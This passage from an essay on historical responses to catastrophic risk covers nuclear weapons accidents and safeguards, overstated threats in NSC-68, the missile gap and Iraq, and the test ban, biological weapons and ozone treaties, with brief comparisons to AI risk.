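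The 2026 article also suggests why people tolerate the danger. Surveys during and since the Cold War have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. The article cites 1986 work by Howard Schuman and colleagues, who found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about. This finding resembles the results of the fear-appeal experiments, in which frightening messages worked better when people had an effective way to respond.

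A yearly risk small enough for each leader to tolerate can also become disastrous as it accumulates. If nuclear war had a 1% chance of happening each year, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and 63% over a century. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits come early and most of its expected harm comes late. This description assumes that deterrence prevents major wars, which many strategists believe but nobody can test directly.

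The article suggests that its argument might also apply to AI. People often describe superintelligence as a risk that humanity has to survive only once, whereas the danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist. The article questions whether the two are so different, since making AI safe might be a long, untidy process and a solution might not last. Each new model could then carry a small risk and a large reward. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

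If that comparison is accurate, developers would find it easiest to accept costly safety measures now, before more of the economy depends on frontier models. But one technology is weak evidence for a general rule. Governments could also keep the bomb for decades without using it again, while AI companies earn money only when people use their products. This use gives more people a stake in keeping AI, but it also exposes faults sooner.

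### Bombers in the air

Once nuclear weapons existed, commanders had to make sure the weapons would always explode on a valid order and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never dilemma". Many safeguards against an accidental explosion add a part that could fail or a step that takes time when the order comes. To people who feared a surprise attack, these safeguards therefore seemed to weaken deterrence, because a weapon that might not work in time would not deter an attacker.

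Airborne alert was the most dangerous result. In the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) argued that an attack could come with about 15 minutes' warning and destroy his bombers on the ground, but that bombers already in the air would survive. By the early 1960s, SAC kept about a dozen B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in flight at any time.

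A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs of nearly four megatons each. Three of the eight crew died. According to the Defense Department's summary, one bomb came down by parachute with little damage and the other broke apart on impact. The summary doesn't say how close either came to exploding. In 1969, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion in the bomb that came down by parachute. He thought a short circuit could plausibly have bypassed the switch as the aircraft broke up.

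In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan warns against treating close calls as successes for a design, as one could with Goldsboro because the switch worked. He used declassified records to test two theories. According to one, well-run organisations can make hazardous technology very safe through training, discipline and backup systems. According to the other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems that leave little time to correct mistakes. SAC was about as disciplined as an organisation can be, yet Sagan found many near misses and a habit of explaining them away.

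Some of the near misses began with the safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium. Another bomb fell into the Mediterranean, and the navy took about 80 days to recover it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to end airborne alert, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it was still needed. The government compromised by cutting the flights to about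 four a day.

Two years and four days later, a B-52 carrying four bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. One crew member died, and plutonium contaminated the ice. The bomber had been circling Thule to confirm that the early-warning radar there was intact, because sudden silence from the radar could have meant a Soviet attack. Sagan points out that the mission, which was meant to prevent a false alarm, could have caused one. If the aircraft had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and seen signs of a nuclear blast.

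The Pentagon took nuclear weapons off airborne alert within about a day of the second accident. The two accidents had embarrassed Washington in allied countries, and the flights had also become less important militarily. By 1968 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based missiles and a fleet of missile submarines, and many would have survived a surprise attack. The commanders gave way mainly because they had lost their best argument for the flights, not because they had changed their minds about safety. McNamara had compared the alternatives after Palomares and reached much the same conclusion about the flights, so continuing them for two more years added risk for little military benefit.

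### Locks and safer warheads

Commanders also resisted locks on nuclear weapons. In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with a single American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, helped promote a coded lock from Sandia that stops a weapon from arming until someone enters the right numbers. Officers objected that the lock might jam, or that the code might never arrive if an attack destroyed headquarters. President John F. Kennedy nevertheless ordered the locks, now called permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962.

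The locks also benefited the military. American law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons, and the visitors doubted that one man with a rifle was enough. Locks let the weapons stay on allied aircraft, ready for use, when they might otherwise have been withdrawn. Safety measures are easier to accept when they let people keep doing something they would otherwise be made to stop.

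Resistance lasted longer where no such bargain was available. The navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles until the 1990s because it feared a submarine might be cut off from whoever held the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that SAC had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, SAC followed the order to install locks but removed most of their value, and outsiders would have found this very hard to detect.

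The longest dispute was about accidents, which coded locks don't prevent. In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard requiring that new weapons have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire or crash. Unlike Compton's reported limit, this standard was official and written down in advance, and engineers could check it.

Sandia's engineers met it with a new electrical design. They enclosed the parts that trigger the explosion behind a barrier that blocks stray current. A "strong link" in the barrier opens only when it receives a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a component that the weapon needs but that fails permanently at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, its failure disables the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link.

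In 1974 Sandia told the government that many older weapons didn't meet the standard and shouldn't be on aircraft ready for takeoff. One of its engineers, Bob Peurifoy, spent much of the next 16 years pressing for changes. SAC and the Air Force preferred to spend their money on new weapons, and replacing old ones would have reduced the number available in the meantime. They could also say that no American weapon had ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. The Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none had led to one, but 32 accidents are too few to show that the risk was as low as one in a million.

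In September 1980, an engine on a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The Air Force nonetheless kept its older short-range missiles on alert bombers until June 1990, removing them only after the heads of the weapons laboratories had raised their concerns with Congress and the press had reported them. The Berlin Wall had fallen seven months earlier, so the decision also sacrificed much less readiness than it would have in 1980.

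That December, a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half of the American stockpile had the new electrical design. The panel also questioned the navy's choice of conventional explosive for the W88 warhead on its Trident missile, which an impact or fire can set off more easily than a newer kind. The safer explosive is heavier for the same power, so each missile would have carried fewer warheads or had a shorter range. The panel asked the government to reconsider the choice because the Soviet threat behind it was receding, but the navy kept the W88 in service with its original explosive.

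## Overstated threats: NSC-68, the missile gap and Iraq

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942 but continued after the evidence no longer supported it. American officials and politicians later overstated threats in 1950, between 1957 and 1961, and in 2002, each time while asking for something expensive. In all three cases the supposed danger was a hostile state and the remedy was more weapons or a war, so they are better evidence about the threat-from-rival frame than about warnings that AI itself is dangerous. A wrong estimate isn't always threat inflation, though. People who reason carefully from poor evidence will sometimes be badly wrong, and it can be hard to tell them from people who exaggerate.

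### NSC-68 and the Korean War

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than Americans had predicted, and in October Communists took power in China. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of national strategy. Paul Nitze, the new head of the State Department's planning staff, led the review, and his team finished it in April. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) describes a struggle between freedom and slavery that could end in the destruction "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". The phrase joins two referent objects, the nation and civilisation, so defending the nation against its rival becomes the same as defending civilisation.

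NSC-68 held that the Soviet Union was seeking world domination. It gave the Joint Chiefs' view that Soviet forces could immediately overrun most of Western Europe, and forecast that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs, enough to do the United States serious damage. It proposed a rapid military build-up in response.

Two of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union, George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, thought NSC-68 exaggerated Soviet ambitions. Bohlen argued that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about controlling their satellites, and only then about expansion. Nitze recalled in a 1993 lecture, printed in Nitze and Drew (1994), *NSC-68*, that he changed the wording but never satisfied them. The final text puts power at home first and the satellites second, but adds that Soviet leaders believed they could achieve these aims only by eliminating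 all effective opposition. This makes expansion, Bohlen's third priority, a condition of the first.

Some of the military figures were wrong too. Intelligence agencies credited the Soviet Union with 175 combat-ready divisions, but later learned that only a third were at full strength. Another third were at half strength and the rest were skeleton units, so the army was roughly half as strong as 175 full divisions would have been. The bomb forecast was much more accurate. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear arsenals, later put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 in 1954. *NSC 68* also acknowledged that the American economy was about four times as large as the Soviet one, but argued that the Soviet Union was already using nearly all of its capacity.

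Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* reports. He guessed that an average citizen spent at most ten minutes a day on foreign affairs, so officials had to be blunt. If they had made their points "clearer than truth", he thought, most other educators did the same. *Dean Acheson and the Birth of the Liberal International Order*, also from the Council, quotes the passage in full. Simplifying for a busy public is defensible, but NSC-68 was a secret paper, and its first readers were the president and his advisers, who had more than ten minutes and needed the qualifications.

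Nitze rejected Acheson's account in 1993 and said his team had wanted to give the president a thorough assessment. In 1953, however, he had described NSC-68 as the start of a campaign for more defence money. He had expected the whole security effort to cost about $50 billion a year, when the military budget was capped at about $13 billion, but the paper gave no figure. If it had, he said then, "we never would have gotten the concurrences", according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze. In 1993 he said Acheson had wanted the government to settle the policy before discussing the price. Either way, readers had to judge the proposed build-up without knowing its cost. The only alternatives the paper presented were isolation, war and carrying on as before. It left out a smaller build-up, which several of the military officers involved had at first preferred.

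NSC-68 didn't raise military spending by itself. Acheson credited the Korean War, saying that "Korea saved us". In April, Truman had sent the paper back and asked for cost estimates, and he still hadn't approved it when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. He signed it on 30 September. After China entered the war that autumn, he endorsed a defence budget for the 1951 fiscal year of $48.2 billion, according to Nitze and Drew, or $58 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

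The Korean War explains why Congress funded the buildup, but not why some of the money went to Europe. In the summer of 1950, Truman asked for an extra $4 billion in military aid, most of it for NATO countries, and sent more American troops to Europe. After the fighting stopped in 1953, defence spending stayed at roughly three times its pre-war level. NSC-68 had given officials a reason to treat an invasion in Asia as part of a worldwide Soviet campaign, and a plan that was ready when Congress was willing to pay. How much difference NSC-68 made is still uncertain, because the invasion also reminded Truman's officials of Germany's attack on Poland in 1939, and they might have armed Europe without Nitze's paper.

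Nitze's defenders have a fair case. The Soviet bomb had just shown that American forecasts could underestimate the Soviet Union, and in February 1950 he had named Korea among the places where Moscow might test American resolve. Soviet archives later confirmed that Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South. Nitze also denied that NSC-68 predicted a war in 1954. He had called 1954 a year of increased danger if the United States did nothing. The paper's weakest part was its certainty about Soviet intentions, since the government's experts disagreed about them.

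### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States still relied on bombers, which a surprise attack might destroy on the ground. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy told voters they were facing "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival" (quoted in Reeves, *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*).

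By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare that month's forecast with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
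| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Much of this error was honest. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, so analysts expected it to deploy the missile in large numbers. But the missile was huge, its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed elaborate equipment. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Nothing in the test programme revealed that decision, and American spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

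Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also lied when he announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that when his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. He was hiding weakness, but the bluff gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles, which made his real position worse.

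The analysts had some evidence against a large programme. They calculated that 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and they found no sign of activity on that scale. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the known test range, and rated none of the others as probable. Like General Groves in 1944, the agencies reasoned that a lack of evidence didn't prove a lack of weapons. But a large programme would probably have left signs, so their estimate should have fallen faster than it did.

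Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, described the evidence on Soviet production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal" in a note for the CIA's director in February 1961. He wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers at all, but the threat was too important for them to refuse. The resulting overestimates were honest, but they caused trouble when politicians compared them with firm American production plans as if both were equally reliable.

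Until January 1960, the Defense Department also told Congress what the Soviet Union could build, not what it probably would build. When the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, switched to the probable figure, the estimated missile gap largely disappeared. Senators suspected a trick, and Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the measure had changed. If officials let people mistake a worst case for a forecast, people may therefore distrust the correction.

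Institutional interest made the error worse. The Air Force bought the bombers and missiles that a larger Soviet force would justify. It kept its own list of suspected launch sites and shared it with the other agencies only after they formally asked. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the CIA's director favoured 400 and the Army and Navy 200. The Army and Navy's forecast was the closest, but they had an interest too, because a small Soviet force weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that their low numbers got little attention because people assumed they had a motive. That suspicion was a good reason to check the forecast, but not to reject it.

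President Eisenhower doubted the gap but couldn't explain why without revealing the spy flights. The flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. That August an American satellite returned its first usable pictures, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said the gap was a hoax. The estimate published in June still gave the Soviet Union 50 to 100 launchers. In September, with better photographs, the agencies cut this to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, insisting on about 50. The true number was still close to the four in the table.

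Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof that no ICBMs were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia came only in late 1961. Kennedy's campaign claims were wrong, but given the evidence he had, they were not plainly dishonest. He said that in an age of uncertainty the country should "err on the side of security".

The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because planners had to order them years before they would know how many the Soviet Union would build. The corrected estimate still predicted, correctly, that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and its drafters thought it could then add 100 or more a year. The historian Tim Naftali told the JFK Library audience that when Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many missiles, the answer was largely political, since nobody wanted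 to risk falling behind in four years' time. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

Correcting the error also did harm. The administration announced publicly that the United States was ahead, and Naftali thinks this humiliation led Khrushchev to apply pressure around the world in 1962, ending in the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had other motives for putting missiles in Cuba, so this is only part of the explanation. A private message might have ended Khrushchev's bluff with less danger, but Naftali found no sign that Kennedy's advisers considered one.

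### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In the summer of 2002 President George W. Bush's administration began to argue publicly for removing Saddam Hussein. It claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had ties to al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bush warned on 7 October that the country couldn't wait for final proof, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud.

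US intelligence agencies had no current estimate covering all of Iraq's weapons programmes when senators asked for one in September 2002. Such estimates usually took months, but the agencies finished this one in under three weeks, on 1 October. Congress authorised war ten days later. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

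Some agencies disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The Air Force doubted that Iraqi drones were mainly for spreading germs. The secret estimate recorded these objections. A public version, released on 4 October, dropped many of the phrases that showed which claims were judgments, and did not identify the Energy Department as one of the sceptics about the tubes. The agencies also thought, with low confidence, that Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States with these weapons unless it expected an invasion. The CIA released part of that judgment on 7 October, but it had little influence on the vote.

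The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney set a rule in November 2001. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind argues that the same thinking led to the Iraq war. Acting on a 1% chance of catastrophe is sensible, but treating it as certain multiplies its weight by a hundred. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it means 1,000 expected deaths. Someone who followed Cheney's rule would accept a war that killed 99,000 people to prevent that attack, even if the war might fail or create new dangers.

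United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 their nuclear chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges. The United States invaded on 20 March. Bush's officials had some reason to doubt the inspectors, since Iraq had deceived them in the 1990s and had come closer to a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War than Western agencies realised. But if officials would not lower their estimate of the threat when inspectors found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, hardly anything short of an invasion could have persuaded them to.

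Nearly 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the Iraq War and the violence that followed. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the war had directly cost the American budget $815 billion by 2014. American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded in 2004 that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a shared assumption that the weapons existed, which it called groupthink, and found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. A second report, in 2008, found that many of the politicians' statements about weapons matched the estimates but left out the disagreements. It also found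 that their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda went beyond what the agencies had concluded.

Chaim Kaufmann, a political scientist, argued in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that open debate should have exposed these claims, because the information needed to refute most of them was available before the war. He thinks debate failed largely because the White House could choose which secret intelligence to release. People also tend to defer to a president on foreign policy, especially after a shock like 11 September, and neither the press nor the opposition party challenged the claims hard enough.

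In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), Robert Jervis disputed the idea that politics explains the mistaken estimate. He argued that Iraq's past behaviour made the conclusion plausible and that better analysts would probably have reached it too, with less confidence. Several governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had banned weapons. In *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued that by 2002 the language of a "war on terror" had left leading Democrats with few arguments they could safely make in public, so better information might not have changed the outcome.

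Jervis is most convincing about chemical weapons, which Iraq had used in the 1980s, and less convincing about the nuclear programme, where the relevant specialists had already rejected the main physical evidence. His account covers the analysts, while much of Kaufmann's covers what politicians did with the analysts' work. Both can be right if the agencies made an honest mistake and the White House then left out their doubts.

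### Telling inflation from honest error

Kaufmann gives signs of threat inflation that an observer can spot without knowing what the speaker privately believes. The speaker may make claims that go beyond what disinterested experts consider plausible, assume the worst on several largely unrelated questions, or accept weak evidence of danger while demanding strong evidence of safety. The reasoning may also be circular, as when officials cited Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

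By these signs, the intelligence agencies' missile estimates look mostly like honest error. The agencies revised them downwards several times, printed dissents beside the main forecast and, within months of getting good photographs, abandoned a view they had defended for four years. The Air Force looks worse, because its forecasts stayed high regardless of the evidence. The public case for war in Iraq shows every sign on Kaufmann's list. NSC-68 falls in between. Nitze's team admitted that its bomb forecast rested on incomplete information, but it presented a disputed reading of Soviet aims as certain and withheld the cost of its proposals.

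Comparing officials' private and public statements is often the most revealing check on whether they believe their own warnings. An official who sincerely overestimates a danger will sound about equally worried in both. Secrecy makes this comparison hard at the time. The public learned of the Iraq dissents in detail only after the invasion and couldn't read NSC-68 until 1975. People who accuse AI companies of fear-mongering could likewise compare a company's internal risk assessments with its public warnings.

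Defenders of these officials point out that buying too few missiles, which might invite an attack, is a worse mistake than buying too many, which wastes money. That is a good reason to prepare for more than the most likely threat, but officials should add the margin when they decide how much to prepare, not when they estimate the threat. If an analyst's best guess is 50 missiles but she reports 100 to be safe, a minister who plans for twice the reported number, also to be safe, will prepare for 200 without knowing that she had already added a margin. The comparison also leaves out the harm that precautions can do. An unnecessary arms build-up can frighten the other side into building more weapons, and the precaution taken against Iraq was a war.

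## Alarms that were followed by restraint

Alarm has also led to restraint. Between 1963 and 1987, three nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, many governments renounced germ weapons, biologists paused some of their most promising experiments, and chemical companies agreed to give up a profitable family of products. Fear played a part each time, but the sacrifice was usually smaller than it appeared.

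### Cuba and the test ban

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days, which gave his advisers time to argue. Many at first wanted an air strike. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, and he chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. The choice was wiser than anyone in Washington knew, because Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons and might have used them against an American invasion.

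Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. He also promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but kept this secret because it looked like weakness. He gave up little military strength when the Jupiters were removed by the following April, because they were nearly obsolete and missile submarines could cover the same targets.

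During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington, and he broadcast his final answer on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which opened at the end of August. The link cost very little, and neither side gave up any weapons for it.

A ban on nuclear tests required more of the United States and the Soviet Union, which had already tried an informal pause with Britain, starting in 1958. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department thought that observing the pause delayed new weapons and endangered national security. The Soviet Union broke the pause in September 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later.

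Talks on a permanent ban on nuclear tests kept failing over inspections. On a seismograph, a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded such visits as spying. After the missile crisis Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, but the Americans wanted seven. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the ban. That removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and the final talks in Moscow took only 12 days. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

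It is hard to say how much the missile crisis contributed. Salem Press credits its aftermath, when both leaders saw the need for a treaty, while Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of radioactive fallout. The timing suggests the crisis mattered more. People had worried about fallout for years, yet Moscow turned down an atmospheric ban without inspections in September 1961, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports, and rejected a similar draft in August 1962. But by the summer of 1963, both sides had also just finished enormous series of tests, so they had less to gain from more, and the Soviet Union had quarrelled openly with China. The crisis probably made the leaders more willing to sign a treaty that had already been proposed.

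The treaty also left the superpowers free to continue the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported it only after Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and each superpower went on to explode more devices underground than it had exploded anywhere before 1963. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' competition but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

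Compliance was good but imperfect. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders. Each superpower could detect the other's leaks but had reasons not to complain, and the National Security Archive (2013) describes how an agreement between them spared both public criticism over possible breaches.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. A state that fears its rival would normally find that very hard, so the sacrifice must have seemed small.

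Many officers doubted that biological weapons were useful. Sunlight and weather can kill or scatter germs, the wind can carry them back to the side that released them, and soldiers take days to fall ill. The United States also had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. The Joint Chiefs would still have preferred to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, so giving up the weapons involved some sacrifice.

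Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* complicates this account. Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and planners probably feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The two explanations are compatible. Weapons that add little to a nuclear arsenal may greatly strengthen a country without one, in which case a ban favours the country that already has the bomb. On this reading, Nixon gave up weapons he hardly needed in the hope that other countries would forgo them too.

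Public alarm was only loosely connected to the biological weapons the United States actually had. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. The writer Ed Regis suggests that the resulting controversy influenced Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, but nerve gas is a chemical weapon. People also spoke of global plagues, although none of the agents in the American arsenal could spread from person to person.

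The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even inspectors would have struggled to verify compliance, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small sample can become a large stock within weeks.

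The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Soviet scientists made weapons from smallpox and plague. Both diseases are contagious, unlike anything in the arsenal Nixon had destroyed. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that Soviet molecular biologists, whose field had suffered decades of official hostility, agreed to work on weapons in exchange for much more laboratory funding.

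In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave nobody the power to inspect the site, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspections they had no good way to find out.

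The treaty was weak partly because the United States was giving up little. A government that expected to lose an important weapon would have insisted on verifying its rival's compliance. The Nixon administration thought nuclear weapons would protect the country even if Moscow cheated, so it could accept a promise. Moscow, which seems to have seen more value in the banned weapons, then broke that promise.

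*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states in the convention and no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. It credits the convention with keeping people safe. Military doubts about the weapons could explain much of this record, but the convention probably strengthened the stigma against using them. Sears counts the convention as a success, and the absence of attacks supports his verdict much more than disarmament does.

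### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third.

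Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists hadn't yet proved what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had set the hole aside as an unexplained anomaly. They relied instead on the general theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The hole alarmed the public, and once researchers had tied it to CFCs, governments tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production.

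The largest manufacturer of CFCs, the American company DuPont, had opposed regulation for years, though in the 1970s it had promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. The science had become stronger, and the company feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American producers alone. DuPont had also looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but largely dropped the work around 1980 because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. A treaty would create a market for substitutes. European producers suspected that DuPont already had one ready, but historians have generally doubted this.

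Even then, DuPont didn't honour its promise when first asked. In February 1988 three American senators reminded the company of it, much as Bernie Sanders reminded AI companies of theirs in 2026. DuPont's chairman answered in early March that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Outside experts had in effect decided that DuPont's condition had been met. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, which made stopping easier.

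Replacing CFCs cost much less than industry had feared. Manufacturers moved to related chemicals that cost more per kilogram, but some electronics firms found they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites the American government's estimates from the time that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The government estimated that the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut CFCs and other countries did not.

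These figures make the ozone problem very different from the race models. Pausing alone achieved nothing in the worked example with two rivals, but a country that acted alone on ozone gained about 65 times what it paid. Although the government placed a high value on each life it expected to save, acting alone would still have been worthwhile if the benefits had been a tenth as large. The United States preferred that other countries act too, but it didn't need to trust them to do so before it acted.

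The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 a fund paid for poorer countries to change their equipment. Every country eventually ratified. Cheating was fairly easy to spot, since anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

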